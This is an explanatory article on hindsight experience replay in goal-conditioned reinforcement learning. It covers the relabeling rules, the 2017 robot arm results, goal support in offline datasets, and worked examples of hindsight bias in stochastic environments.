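# Hindsight relabeling and the goals an agent never achieved in training

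## Goal-conditioned agents and how hindsight relabeling trains them

Hindsight relabeling is a method for training reinforcement learning agents that take a goal as an input. The agent receives a goal, acts, and often fails to reach it. The training algorithm then replaces the original goal in the stored record with something the agent did achieve, and trains the agent as though that had been the goal from the start. Suppose a robot arm has the task of pushing a box to the left edge of a table and leaves it in the middle. After relabeling, the same movements are a correct example of how to push a box to the middle. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of the method, usually called HER.

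### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a sequence of steps, each with a state s. For a robot arm, the state might be the angle and speed of every joint and the position of every object on the table. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a successor state s′. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and an episode is a run of transitions up to some time limit. In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can lead to different successors, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each one.

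Every transition also yields a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible on average. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, as in the original HER experiments, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.36 of its full value.

Many algorithms find good actions by learning a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In a goal-conditioned agent, the policy and the critic also take the goal g as input, so the critic becomes Q(s, a, g). A single network can then estimate values for many goals.

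The reward in this setting is usually as plain as possible. Write φ(s) for the goal that state s satisfies, its achieved goal. The reward r is 1 if φ(s′) = g and 0 otherwise, and success ends the task. The critic learns by the Bellman update, which moves Q(s, a, g) a little way toward this target:

r + γ · (1 − r) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

If the transition achieves the goal, the target is 1. Otherwise, it is γ times the highest value available from the next state for the same goal. Repeating this update over many transitions spreads value backwards from the goal. In a deterministic world with γ = 0.98, the right action is worth 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.98 when it is two steps away, and about 0.96 when it is three steps away.

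Where outcomes are random, the critic has to average over possible next states, so its value becomes a discounted probability of success. An action that reaches the goal immediately half the time, and otherwise makes it unreachable, should have the value 0.5. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, derive the same interpretation for a variant in which the agent keeps receiving reward after success, except that the value is the discounted probability times a constant. A wrong value in the critic is therefore a wrong estimate of how likely, or how soon, an action leads to the goal.

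### The goal as an extra argument

This idea long predates deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal changes over time. It keeps a table DG(s, a, g) of the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a. After each transition, the algorithm moves the entry toward one plus the smallest expected number of steps to g from the next state. This is the Bellman update with step counts in place of discounted reward.

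A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, points out that the update depends on how s, a and s′ are related, and that the goal is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". One step in the world can therefore update the table for every goal, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. With these all-goals updates, DG-learning needed an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning to cope with changing goals. However, the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so a grid of a thousand locations with four possible moves takes four million entries, and each step triggers a thousand updates.

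Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes both state and goal as inputs. The network can then apply what it has learned about one goal to similar goals, and it returns a value even for a combination of state and goal that did not occur in training. One of their training procedures draws a stored transition and a goal at random and applies a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning. They explicitly leave aside where the goals should come from, which matters a good deal in practice because a randomly drawn transition rarely achieves a randomly drawn goal.

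### Why a reward for success alone teaches so little

If a critic starts at 0 everywhere, every target in the Bellman update is 0 + γ · 0 = 0 until some transition achieves its goal. The update changes nothing, and all actions keep the same value. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a slightly different reward, −1 for each step on which the goal is unmet and 0 when it is met. Without a success, every value then sinks toward −50 (−1/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.98), so the values still don't favor any action. A failed episode contains information about how the world works, but none of it reaches the policy.

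The bit-flipping task makes the problem easy to see. The state is a string of n bits, action i flips bit i, and each episode draws a random starting string and a random target. The agent has n steps, enough to correct every wrong bit. A person would solve this at a glance. An agent that has learned nothing about its goal visits at most n new strings in an episode, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. At best, it will reach the target about once in 630 episodes with 13 bits, and about once in 27 billion with 40 bits.

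The experiment used DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, in this case a small one with a single hidden layer of 256 units. DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits without HER, but up to 50 bits with it. At 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets. No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them, so the network must have learned a general rule (flip the bits that differ) and applied it to targets it had never trained on. Few real tasks have such a regular rule, though.

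Better exploration would not have helped plain DQN. As Andrychowicz and colleagues point out, the agent already sees many different states, but there are too many to search. Another standard remedy is a shaped reward, which rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal, in this case for having fewer wrong bits. This solves the toy problem, but someone has to define "closer", which is much harder for a robot handling objects.

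### The algorithm

HER leaves the success-only reward alone and changes the goals attached to the data. It runs as a loop:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal g. This is the commanded goal. Run the current policy toward g until the episode ends, with some randomness in the actions for the sake of exploration.
2. Store every transition in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience, along with g and the reward under g.
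3. For each transition, pick one or more substitute goals g′ from the goals achieved in the same episode. The simplest rule takes φ of the final state. Other rules train different goals and can work considerably better.
4. Compute the reward again, this time for g′, and store another copy of the transition with the new goal and the new reward. In this copy g′ is the relabeled goal.
5. Draw random batches from the buffer, which now mixes commanded and relabeled goals, and apply the goal-conditioned Bellman update. Then collect more episodes.

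A three-bit example shows what the relabeled copies add. The agent starts at 000 with the commanded goal 111. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, and finishes at 001. Under the commanded goal, the whole episode earns nothing. Under the relabeled goal 001, the last transition is a success, and the Bellman update carries its value back to the start:

| Transition | Reward for commanded goal 111 | Reward for relabeled goal 001 | Value for goal 001 after training |
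|---|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100 → 101 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 101 → 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent took a detour here, since flipping the third bit would have led straight from 000 to 001. HER can still learn the direct route. Once the buffer contains a direct transition from 000 to 001, from any episode, with 001 as its goal, that action has a value of 1, compared with 0.96 for the detour, and the policy will choose it. In this respect HER differs from goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, a simpler related method that has no critic and trains the policy to repeat whatever action came before the achieved goal.

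### Why the goal can change after the fact

Relabeling is valid because the commanded goal influences which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. A given push moves a box the same way whatever the robot was trying to accomplish. The next state follows p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the goal g. A stored transition is therefore a real observation of the world under any goal, and only the reward needs recomputing. Schaul and colleagues use the same property to distinguish a new goal, which changes only the reward, from a new task, which may change how the world behaves.

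This argument has a gap because the algorithm picks the relabeled goal g′ after seeing what happened. In a stochastic environment, picking goals this way overrepresents lucky outcomes, an error called hindsight bias.

The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. The stored actions came from a policy pursuing g, but the critic has to learn about pursuing g′. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the best next action according to the critic, whatever the agent actually did next. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that relabeling relies heavily on this ability. Ordinary replay data come from a slightly older version of the current policy, whereas relabeled data can come from a policy that was pursuing a very different goal. They therefore rule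 out targets that sum rewards over several consecutive steps, unless the algorithm corrects for the mismatch.

Finally, HER needs a mapping φ from states to goals and a reward function that it can evaluate for any goal. Formally, φ only has to map each state to a goal that the state satisfies. If goals are complete states, φ returns the state unchanged. If a goal is only a horizontal position, φ((x, y)) = x. For a robot moving a box, φ can return the box's position and ignore the arm. Plappert and colleagues built these requirements into a programming interface for OpenAI's Gym toolkit, in which each observation includes both the desired goal and the achieved goal.

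The requirement excludes some problems. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that HER assumes each state achieves one unique goal. In the survival game they study, a single frame can satisfy both "own a stone pickaxe" and "have a furnace to the right".

### The robot arm experiments of 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran their main tests on a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The three tasks were to push a box across a table, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The goal was always a target position for the object. They trained the arm with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. Because it is impossible to check every continuous action to find the maximum in the Bellman update, DDPG trains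 a separate policy network to propose actions that the critic rates highly.

DDPG alone solved none of these tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states brought some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all of them almost perfectly, though sliding required a better relabeling rule than "take the final state". HER helped even when every episode had the same commanded goal, and learning was faster still when the goals varied. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER learned any of the tasks from the shaped rewards the team tried. In some of those runs the arm learned not to touch the box, perhaps because the reward penalized every clumsy push.

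At first the team could not train any policy for the pick-and-place task, so they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. A plausible explanation for the initial failure is that an arm that never lifts the box achieves only goals on the table, so relabeling produces no goals in the air. The team later found that they didn't need to start episodes with the box in the gripper if some of the commanded goals were on the table and some in the air.

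The pick-and-place policy was also transferred from simulation to a physical arm, with no further training on the real machine. It succeeded in two trials out of five. The policy had trained on exact box positions, but the camera system supplied slightly wrong ones. After retraining in simulation with about a centimeter of random error in the observations, it succeeded in all five trials. These results show that the transfer can work, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

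The simulated comparison has firmer support because Plappert and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, repeated it a year later on revised Fetch tasks and on a simulated Shadow Hand with 24 joints. HER with success-only rewards again performed much better than the other methods, except on a reaching task so easy that every method solved it. Turning a pen in the fingers remained only partly solved.

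### Where relabeling is used now

Matthews and colleagues describe HER as "the ubiquitous method for goal relabelling" when the reward is binary and arrives at the end. Much of the current work is offline, meaning that the learner trains on a fixed dataset without acting in the world. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for this setting, contains 85 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and drawing. Because the recordings have no rewards or goal labels, relabeling has to supply every training goal, not just extra ones, from the states in the dataset.

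OGBench also uses the whole state as the goal. The designer doesn't have to decide what matters, but an agent that only needs to place a cube must also reproduce the final pose of the robot's arm. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) measured the effect of this on manipulation tasks, averaging over five learning algorithms. Training on full-state goals gave a success rate of 24.5%, compared with 60.6% for training with a φ that kept only the variables used to score the task. Their own method, which varies which variables count during training and lets the user choose among them afterwards, reached 55.0%. These results suggest that the choice of φ can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

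Relabeling works on physical robots too. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a four-legged robot wander through a room on random commands, then trained a policy on a consumer laptop to reach the place shown in a photograph. Half of the critic's training goals came from later in the same trajectory, and the rest from anywhere in the recorded data. With two hours of data and the larger of two image encoders, the robot reached its goal in 100% of trials in an empty room, 85% in a furnished office and 85% in a bigger, more cluttered room. Large pretrained navigation models, which had not been trained on data from those rooms, succeeded in at most 25% of trials. The 120 minutes in the title refer to a smaller run with one hour of recording, where the success rates were 85%, 38% and 38%.

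The method has also spread beyond robotics. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers HER for engineers who control industrial processes. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adapts it to goals written in logic, and other researchers relabel instructions in ordinary language.

In all of these cases, the agent's past behavior or its dataset largely determines which goals appear in training. The set of goals with any chance of appearing is the goal support. A goal inside the support may come up thousands of times and still have the wrong value, for instance because the action that once reached it was a fluke. The network also returns a value for goals outside the support, such as a photograph of a room the robot has never entered, but no training step has compared that value with anything. The same is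 true of a state-goal pair whose starting state and goal never occurred together in training. Some untrained goals are reachable, while others cannot be reached by any behavior. Anyone who trains or evaluates such an agent therefore has to ask whether its values are right for the goals it trained on, and what it does when given other goals.

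## Choosing the relabeling rule: which goals it trains and which it leaves out

HER replaces a commanded goal with an achieved one, but an episode offers many achieved goals. The rule for picking among them determines what the agent trains on. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules for relabeling a stored transition:

- *final*: the goal achieved in the last state of the episode
- *future*: k random goals from states that came after the transition in the same episode
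- *episode*: k random goals from anywhere in the same episode, before or after the transition
- *random*: k random goals from all the states encountered so far in training

Offline learners usually draw goals from several sources. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains its value function with a common mix, in which the goal is the current state with probability 0.2, a later state from the same trajectory with probability 0.5, and a random state from the whole dataset with probability 0.3. Using the current state as the goal gives an immediate reward, because these learners compute the reward from the state the agent is in, not the one it moves to. Later states train the value function on long routes, and random states cover a broad range of goals.

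The number of steps to the later state follows a geometric distribution. An offset of n steps has probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, so nearby states are chosen more often than distant ones. At γ = 0.99, the average offset is 100 steps. If the offset runs past the end of the trajectory, Park and colleagues' version for OGBench uses the last state. On short trajectories, this makes the sampler behave almost like *final*. With 20 states left and γ = 0.99, it picks the last one about 83% of the time (0.99¹⁹). *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this on maze datasets made of short trajectories by choosing uniformly among later states and drawing more random goals.

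### How much of the training uses commanded goals

Online HER stores each transition once with its commanded goal and k times with relabeled ones, so the training goals follow a mixture:

p_train(g) = 1/(k+1) · p_commanded(g) + k/(k+1) · p_achieved(g)

Here p_commanded is the distribution from which the designer draws goals for new episodes, and p_achieved is the distribution of goals that the relabeling rule produces from visited states. Commanded goals make up half of the training data at k = 1, 20% at k = 4, 11% at k = 8 and 6% at k = 16. Some programmers set the relabeled share directly. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, relabel 85% of samples, which is equivalent to a k between 5 and 6.

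The achieved goals in the mixture change during training. At first the agent achieves only easy goals, but as it improves it achieves harder ones, which then enter the buffer. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

In HER, the copy of the episode with the commanded goal gives the agent evidence of failure. Under *future*, every relabeled goal is one that the episode went on to achieve. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies the resulting weakness in goal-conditioned supervised learning, a form of behavioral cloning that trains only on relabeled goals. If the agent aims for g and ends up far away, the training treats the episode as a good demonstration of reaching a different goal, but never as evidence that the actions were unsuitable for g.

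### When the goal support equals the visited states

Online HER trains on a mixture of commanded and relabeled goals, so it trains on every goal the designer might command, including goals the agent has never achieved. At k = 4, one training sample in five has a commanded goal.

Offline learning has no commanded goals, so every training goal comes from a state in the dataset. Online, every training goal likewise comes from a visited state if the algorithm discards commanded goals and keeps only relabeled ones. In both cases the support contains only the goals φ(s) of visited states, and it contains all of them exactly when the sampler can draw any visited state. *Random* and the offline mixture can. *Future* on its own leaves out states that occur only at the start of a trajectory, and *final* draws only end states.

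Training can also be limited to achieved goals even when the algorithm keeps the commanded goals. Matthews and colleagues command only goals that the agent has observed at least once, to avoid unreachable ones. Their HER agent therefore never trains on a goal it has not already achieved.

A goal can be in the support of the training goal distribution without the agent learning to reach it. If the agent never achieves a commanded goal, the critic gets many updates for that goal but no example of success.

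### Counting state-goal pairs

A goal can also be in the support and still never occur together with most starting states. Take a dataset of two trajectories, A-B-C-D and A-E-F, in a world that also contains a state G that neither trajectory visits. Four states have outgoing transitions: A, B, C and E. Each could have any of the six other states as its goal, which makes 24 state-goal pairs. The rules cover very different numbers of them:

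| Starting state | *final* | *future* | *episode* | *random* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, F | B, C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E, F | B, C, D, E, F |
| B | D | C, D | A, C, D | A, C, D, E, F |
| C | D | D | A, B, D | A, B, D, E, F |
| E | F | F | A, F | A, B, C, D, F |
| Pairs trained, out of 24 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 20 |

No rule trains any of the four pairs with G. The other gaps depend on the rule. For example, D is in the support under *future*, but the agent never trains on getting from E to D.

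That gap matters if a route exists. Suppose a third recording goes from E to C. The agent could then travel from E through C to D, but *future* pairs the new transition only with C. *Random* can pair it with D, and the Bellman target is then 0.98 · 1 = 0.98, because the critic has already learned a value of 1 for reaching D from C, one step away. Combining pieces of different trajectories is called stitching.

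Some of the pairs that *random* adds are less useful. For example, no recorded path connects B to F, because the recorded moves from B lead to C and then D, where the data stop. The critic's target for that pair depends on its estimate for reaching F from D, which no transition corrects. The count of 20 is therefore an upper limit on what the agent can learn directly from these data.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes relabeling as a way to create pairs of source and target states, and attributes much of HER's success to the diversity of those pairs. If only diversity mattered, *random* would be the best rule.

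### What the 2017 comparison found

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the four rules with different values of k on the pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks, and *random* did worst. Unlike *random*, the *final*, *future* and *episode* rules all solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly at every value of k. Only *future* solved sliding almost perfectly. In all cases *future* did best with k = 4 or k = 8.

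Performance fell when k rose above 8. The team thinks this happened because too little of the buffer then holds commanded goals, which fits the mixture formula. They also tried relabeling with goals close to those achieved soon afterwards, instead of the achieved goals themselves, but this did no better than *future*.

The comparison makes *future* with k = 4 a sensible default for similar problems. But it covers only three tasks with one simulated arm, and in all three the goal was the position of a single object. It provides little evidence about how the rule would perform on datasets of short recordings, or on tasks where the agent must combine parts of several episodes.

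### Nearby goals against coverage

*Future* works well because the recorded episode contains a complete path to the goal. If the goal lies three steps ahead, three recorded transitions connect the current state to it, and the critic can pass value back along them. *Random* rarely provides such a path. In a buffer of 1,000 equally long episodes, it picks a goal from the transition's own episode about once in 1,000 draws. Nearly all the other draws give a reward of 0 and a target that depends on the critic's estimate for the next state. Early in training those estimates are poor, so these updates become useful only later.

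The drawback of *future* is that it leaves out pairs from different trajectories. The OGBench results suggest using different rules for the critic and the policy. Park and colleagues found that it is usually better to train the policy only on goals from later in the same trajectory, even when the critic also trains on random ones. The exceptions were their "stitch" datasets, where the agent must join short trajectories, and their "explore" datasets of highly suboptimal behavior. Vélez García and colleagues also train their policies only on future goals, while their critics use the 0.2/0.5/0.3 mixture. On the two trajectories above, such a critic would train on 20 pairs and the policy on 9.

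In OGBench's Scene and Puzzle tasks, policies trained only on future goals could still do some stitching, although they had never trained on the state-goal pairs they were tested on. Park and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it depends on the "seemingly 'magical'" generalization of neural networks. They leave open how to train a policy on random goals without losing performance.

If the set of goals is finite, a designer can avoid choosing a relabeling rule by using every transition to train on every goal. Matthews and colleagues did this in the survival game Craftax with a network that outputs the values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, training it was only 34% slower than training on one goal per transition, whereas relabeling each transition 512 times would have been 264 times slower than their network. The all-goals network clearly outperformed HER on these 512 goals, but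 HER did better on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. The network made progress on many hard goals but often did worse on easy ones, probably because it had to spread its capacity over the whole set.

For some agents, *future* is also the wrong distribution. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), the policy follows a plan made of subgoals, and the critic takes two goals as input: the final goal of the episode and the goal that determines the reward. Choosing the second goal by *future* gave the lowest success rate of three options, and the agent learned in only one of the mazes. Drawing it from the current plan worked much better. Training on every goal in the plan did as well or better, but took more computation. *Future* probably did worst because the policy uses the critic to evaluate subgoals on the plan, and *future* often trains the critic on other goals.

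The choice of rule depends on which state-goal pairs the agent will face in use. If most goals lie within a single episode of the starting state, *future* with k = 4 is a good starting point. If the agent has to connect short recordings, it needs more randomly chosen goals, at least for training the critic. If a planner supplies the goals, training should include the goals that planner produces.

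### The pick-and-place case

The pick-and-place experiments show that an agent can train on a goal from the first episode and still learn nothing from it. The box started on the table, and every commanded target was between 10 and 45 centimeters up, so the arm had to grasp the box rather than push it. Under *final* with one relabeled copy, these targets made up half of the training goals, but training failed until the team started half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper.

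If the arm never lifts the box, relabeling produces no goals with the box in the air. Relabeling is even less useful when the arm never touches the box. The goal is the box's position, so if the box stays still, every state in the episode achieves the same goal. The relabeled goal is then already met before the arm moves, and every action looks equally good.

Zhang and Stadie measured this effect with the achieved-goal change ratio, the percentage of episodes in which the achieved goal at the end differs from the one at the start. On the Fetch tasks, this ratio often rose before the success rate did. They argue that most of the training signal comes from episodes where the achieved goal changes. For behavioral cloning, the ratio under random actions also appeared to correlate with final performance across their tasks. Computing the ratio under random actions requires no training, so it is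 an easy first test of whether relabeling will have useful episodes to learn from. Here, though, it would have missed part of the problem, because pushing the box around the table raises the ratio without producing any goals in the air.

Starting with the box already grasped avoided this problem because any arm movement could then carry the box through the air, and relabeling turned the box's positions into training goals. The team needed to record only one such starting state.

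The team later solved the problem by commanding some targets on the table and some in the air, without changing the relabeling rule or the starting states. Andrychowicz and colleagues don't explain why this worked. Table targets may have given the agent goals it could already reach, so that it handled the box more often and sometimes lifted it. Or the network may have extended what it had learned about table targets to targets slightly above the table. The reported experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. When relabeling stalls, the commanded goals also deserve attention, because they shape the behavior that supplies the relabeled goals.

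### Relabeling as inferring the goal that a trajectory serves

The four rules are heuristics for goals that are states. They offer no help with a task such as "run in this direction using little energy", which no single state achieves. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive a more general rule from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behavior what reward it was pursuing. For a trajectory τ, their rule draws a new goal or task g with probability

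q(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(R_g(τ) − log Z(g))

Here p(g) is the prior probability of task g, and R_g(τ) is the total reward the trajectory τ would earn on that task. Z(g) measures how much reward trajectories in general can earn on the task, so subtracting log Z(g) corrects for tasks that are easy or generously rewarded.

Suppose trajectory 1 would earn 10 on an easy task and 1 on a hard one, and trajectory 2 would earn 8 and 3. Picking the task with the highest reward assigns both trajectories to the easy task. If these are the only two trajectories, log Z is about 10.1 for the easy task and 3.1 for the hard one. After subtracting log Z, trajectory 1 scores −0.1 on the easy task and −2.1 on the hard one, while trajectory 2 scores −2.1 and −0.1. Trajectory 2 is now more likely to be assigned to the hard task, where it earns more than trajectory 1.

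*Final* follows as a special case when the reward is 0 if the last state equals the goal and minus infinity otherwise, because every goal except the last state then has probability zero. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this reward rarely measures success in the way people care about. Zhang and Stadie object that it doesn't match goal-conditioned Q-learning in practice, where the agent typically gets a reward of -1 for each step before it reaches the goal. The derivation therefore explains *final* better than it explains *future*, the rule that worked best.

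Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that their relabeling never moves the data further from the ideal distribution, in which better trajectories for a task are exponentially more likely. The rule picks the best available labeling, and keeping the commanded goals is one of the options, so the result can't be worse. Once the policy is optimal, the commanded labels are already right and relabeling changes nothing. The theorem covers only the labels on existing trajectories. Relabeling doesn't add trajectories toward goals the agent has never approached, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn well from the new labels.

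The inference view also changes which goals can enter training. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) draws candidate tasks from the task distribution. For each candidate, the algorithm ranks the new trajectory against recent ones, and it keeps the task on which the new trajectory ranks highest. A trajectory can therefore receive a task that no trajectory has completed, provided it did relatively well on that task. This requires a reward that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, because all failures tie when only success is rewarded. On the paper's navigation and manipulation tasks, the method reached higher final performance than the baselines with as little as 20% of the interaction.

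### Relabeling with sets of goals

Goal-set relabeling, which Vélez García and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses a set of states containing the achieved state as the new goal. For example, an agent that reaches a state with a cube at a certain spot has also achieved the goal "cube at this spot, arm anywhere". The achieved state satisfies every set that contains it, but ordinary relabeling with full states uses only the smallest such set, the state itself.

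The method describes each set with a query q, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each state variable. A one means that the variable counts toward success. Given a reference state g, the goal set is

G(g, q) = {s′ : q ⊙ s′ = q ⊙ g}

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one, so that only the variables marked 1 have to match. With continuous variables, a match within a tolerance is enough. In the single-cube task the state has 28 variables, so one achieved state belongs to 2²⁸ − 1 such sets, about 268 million. Training samples a few of them. In the main version, 15% of queries include every variable, 15% include a random selection, and the rest include blocks of neighboring variables.

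Giving the network a learned placeholder for each variable that doesn't count enlarges the goal support without new data. "Cube at this spot" is then the same goal input whatever the arm was doing, so it enters the support once any recorded state has the cube there. A user can then ask for it with a reference state whose combination of cube position and arm pose never occurred. A goal that specifies both the cube and the arm still needs a recorded state that matches both.

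The gains over full-state goals were uneven. With one trained model and goals from held-out data, success rose from 65% to 99% for positions of a lifted cube and from 78% to 98% for positions of the robot's hand. It stayed about the same for the cube's rotation, at 57% compared with 58%, and fell from 52% to 29% for position and rotation together. Vélez García and colleagues suggest limited data and interference between queries as possible causes. In a maze where the state contains little besides the agent's position, average success barely changed, as expected. In a maze with a four-legged robot, success fell sharply for two of the five learning algorithms, from 82% to 54% and from 61% to 30%.

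## Why relabeling overvalues lucky outcomes in random environments

Hindsight bias arises in stochastic environments because the *final* and *future* strategies select goals after the outcome is known. An action that sometimes reaches a goal appears in the training data for that goal mostly when it worked, so the critic overestimates how often it works.

### How the relabeled goal changes the odds

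Suppose the agent takes action a in state s. Write f(g | s′) for the probability that a training copy of this transition has the goal g when the successor is s′. Averaging over the possible successors gives the overall probability of goal g after that action:

f(g | s, a) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · f(g | s′)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each successor among the copies that have goal g:

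p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) · f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a)

The Bellman update should weight each successor by its true probability, p(s′ | s, a), but for goal g it uses the probability on the left-hand side. The two differ by a factor of f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a), which compares how often g is the training goal after this successor with how often it is the training goal after the action in general. The critic therefore trains too often on successors that tend to lead to g, where the ratio is above 1, and too rarely on successors that make g unreachable, where it is below 1. If g is equally likely after every successor, the ratio is 1 and there is no bias.

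In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) derive a fuller version of the ratio that also depends on the commanded goal and the number of steps left in the episode. They call the effect a survivorship bias because relabeling shows the critic an action's successes and hides many of its failures. They use the ratio to correct for this bias.

### A gamble that looks better than it is

An agent at a fork has to reach a goal g. A shortcut gets it there in one step with probability p = 0.25 and otherwise traps it permanently. A safe route takes six steps and always works. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward depends on the state the agent is in, so a goal n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ. The true value of the shortcut is therefore 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.225, and that of the safe route is 0.9⁶ = 0.531. Rewarding the move into the goal, as HER does, would divide both values by 0.9 and leave their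 order unchanged.

Suppose the buffer contains 100 gambles, all with commanded goal g. HER stores each one once with its commanded goal and k = 4 times with the goal achieved at the end. The episode ends right after the gamble, so the *final* and *future* strategies give the same goals.

| Outcome | Gambles | Copies with g as commanded goal | Copies with g as relabeled goal | All copies with goal g |
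|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached g | 25 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Trapped | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The 75 failures also produce 300 relabeled copies, but those have the trap as their goal and contain no information about g. Of the 200 copies with goal g, 125 are successes, so the gamble appears to work 62.5% of the time. The critic's estimate for the gamble is therefore 0.625 · 0.9 = 0.563, which is above 0.531. As a result, the agent takes the gamble and lands in the trap three times out of four.

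The ratio gives the same answer. Every copy of a successful gamble has goal g, but only one in five copies of a failed gamble does, so f(g | s, a) = 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.4. The ratio is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 for success and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for failure, which raises the gamble's probability of success in the relabeled data for g from 0.25 to 0.25 · 2.5 = 0.625. The safe route keeps its correct value because each of its steps has only one possible next state.

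In general, the estimated success rate is p(k + 1)/(1 + kp), which rises with k:

| k | Estimated success rate | Value of the gamble | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.225 | safe route |
| 1 | 40% | 0.360 | safe route |
| 3 | 57% | 0.514 | safe route |
| 4 | 62.5% | 0.563 | gamble |
| 8 | 75% | 0.675 | gamble |
| 16 | 85% | 0.765 | gamble |

The preference switches at k = 4, one of the two settings that worked best on the simulated robot arm. Collecting more episodes would not help, because the estimate depends on the proportions of successes and failures, which stay the same.

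So far every gamble had g as its commanded goal, but in practice agents train on many goals. A failed gamble lowers the estimate for g only if g was the commanded goal. If this is true of only a share c of the gambles, the estimated success rate becomes p(k + c)/(c + kp). Halving c has the same effect as doubling k. At k = 4, the estimate is 75% when half of the gambles were aimed at g and 93% when a tenth were. At c = 0, the critic trains on no failures for g and values the gamble at 0.9, as if it always worked. This is the case for an offline learner that draws all its goals from *future*.

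Spreading the risk over several steps does not change the overestimate under *final*. Suppose two random steps in a row replace the gamble, and each succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to the trap. With k = 4 and every attempt aimed at g, the critic estimates a 75% chance of success for the first step and 83% for the second. The product is again 62.5%, while the true chance is 25%.

When goals are continuous, an arm almost never lands on exactly the coordinates it was commanded to reach, so relabeling almost never produces the commanded goal. Schramm and colleagues prove that, for a critic that takes the commanded goal and the reward goal as separate inputs, the training target is therefore unbiased wherever the two are the same. They warn that the network may still be biased there, because it also trains on relabeled goals and its outputs for neighboring goals influence each other.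 If the network is smooth, the discrete calculation is probably still a good guide to the direction of the error, though not to its exact size.

### The freeze action

In their 2018 list of open research questions, Plappert and colleagues wrote that HER changes the joint distribution of states, actions, next states and goals "in an unprincipled way", which could in theory make training impossible in an extremely stochastic environment. Their example was an action that moves the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Whatever state the agent lands in becomes the relabeled goal, so the action looks perfect in hindsight. They had not noticed the problem in practice, but it was unlikely to appear in their robot simulations, where the same action has almost the same effect each time.

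Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved a theorem based on a similar example. It applies to any environment with a finite number of states, plus one added action, a*, which sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there forever. They assume that the agent explores every action and can visit every state, whatever its commanded goal. Under these assumptions, if HER's values have settled, they are too high for a* in every unfrozen state and for every goal.

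With S states, the true chance that a* lands on the goal is 1/S. The proof shows that in HER's training data, the chance of landing on the goal, given that it is the training goal, is always higher. For example, suppose there are 100 states, k = 4, and the agent uses a* equally often for every commanded goal. Then p and c in the formula for the gamble are both 0.01, and the estimated success rate is 80.2% instead of 1%.

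The theorem shows that HER overvalues a*, but whether the agent prefers a* depends on the alternatives. With the numbers above and γ = 0.98, a route that is certain to reach the goal would still have a higher value than the random jump if it took at most 11 steps, and a lower value if it took longer.

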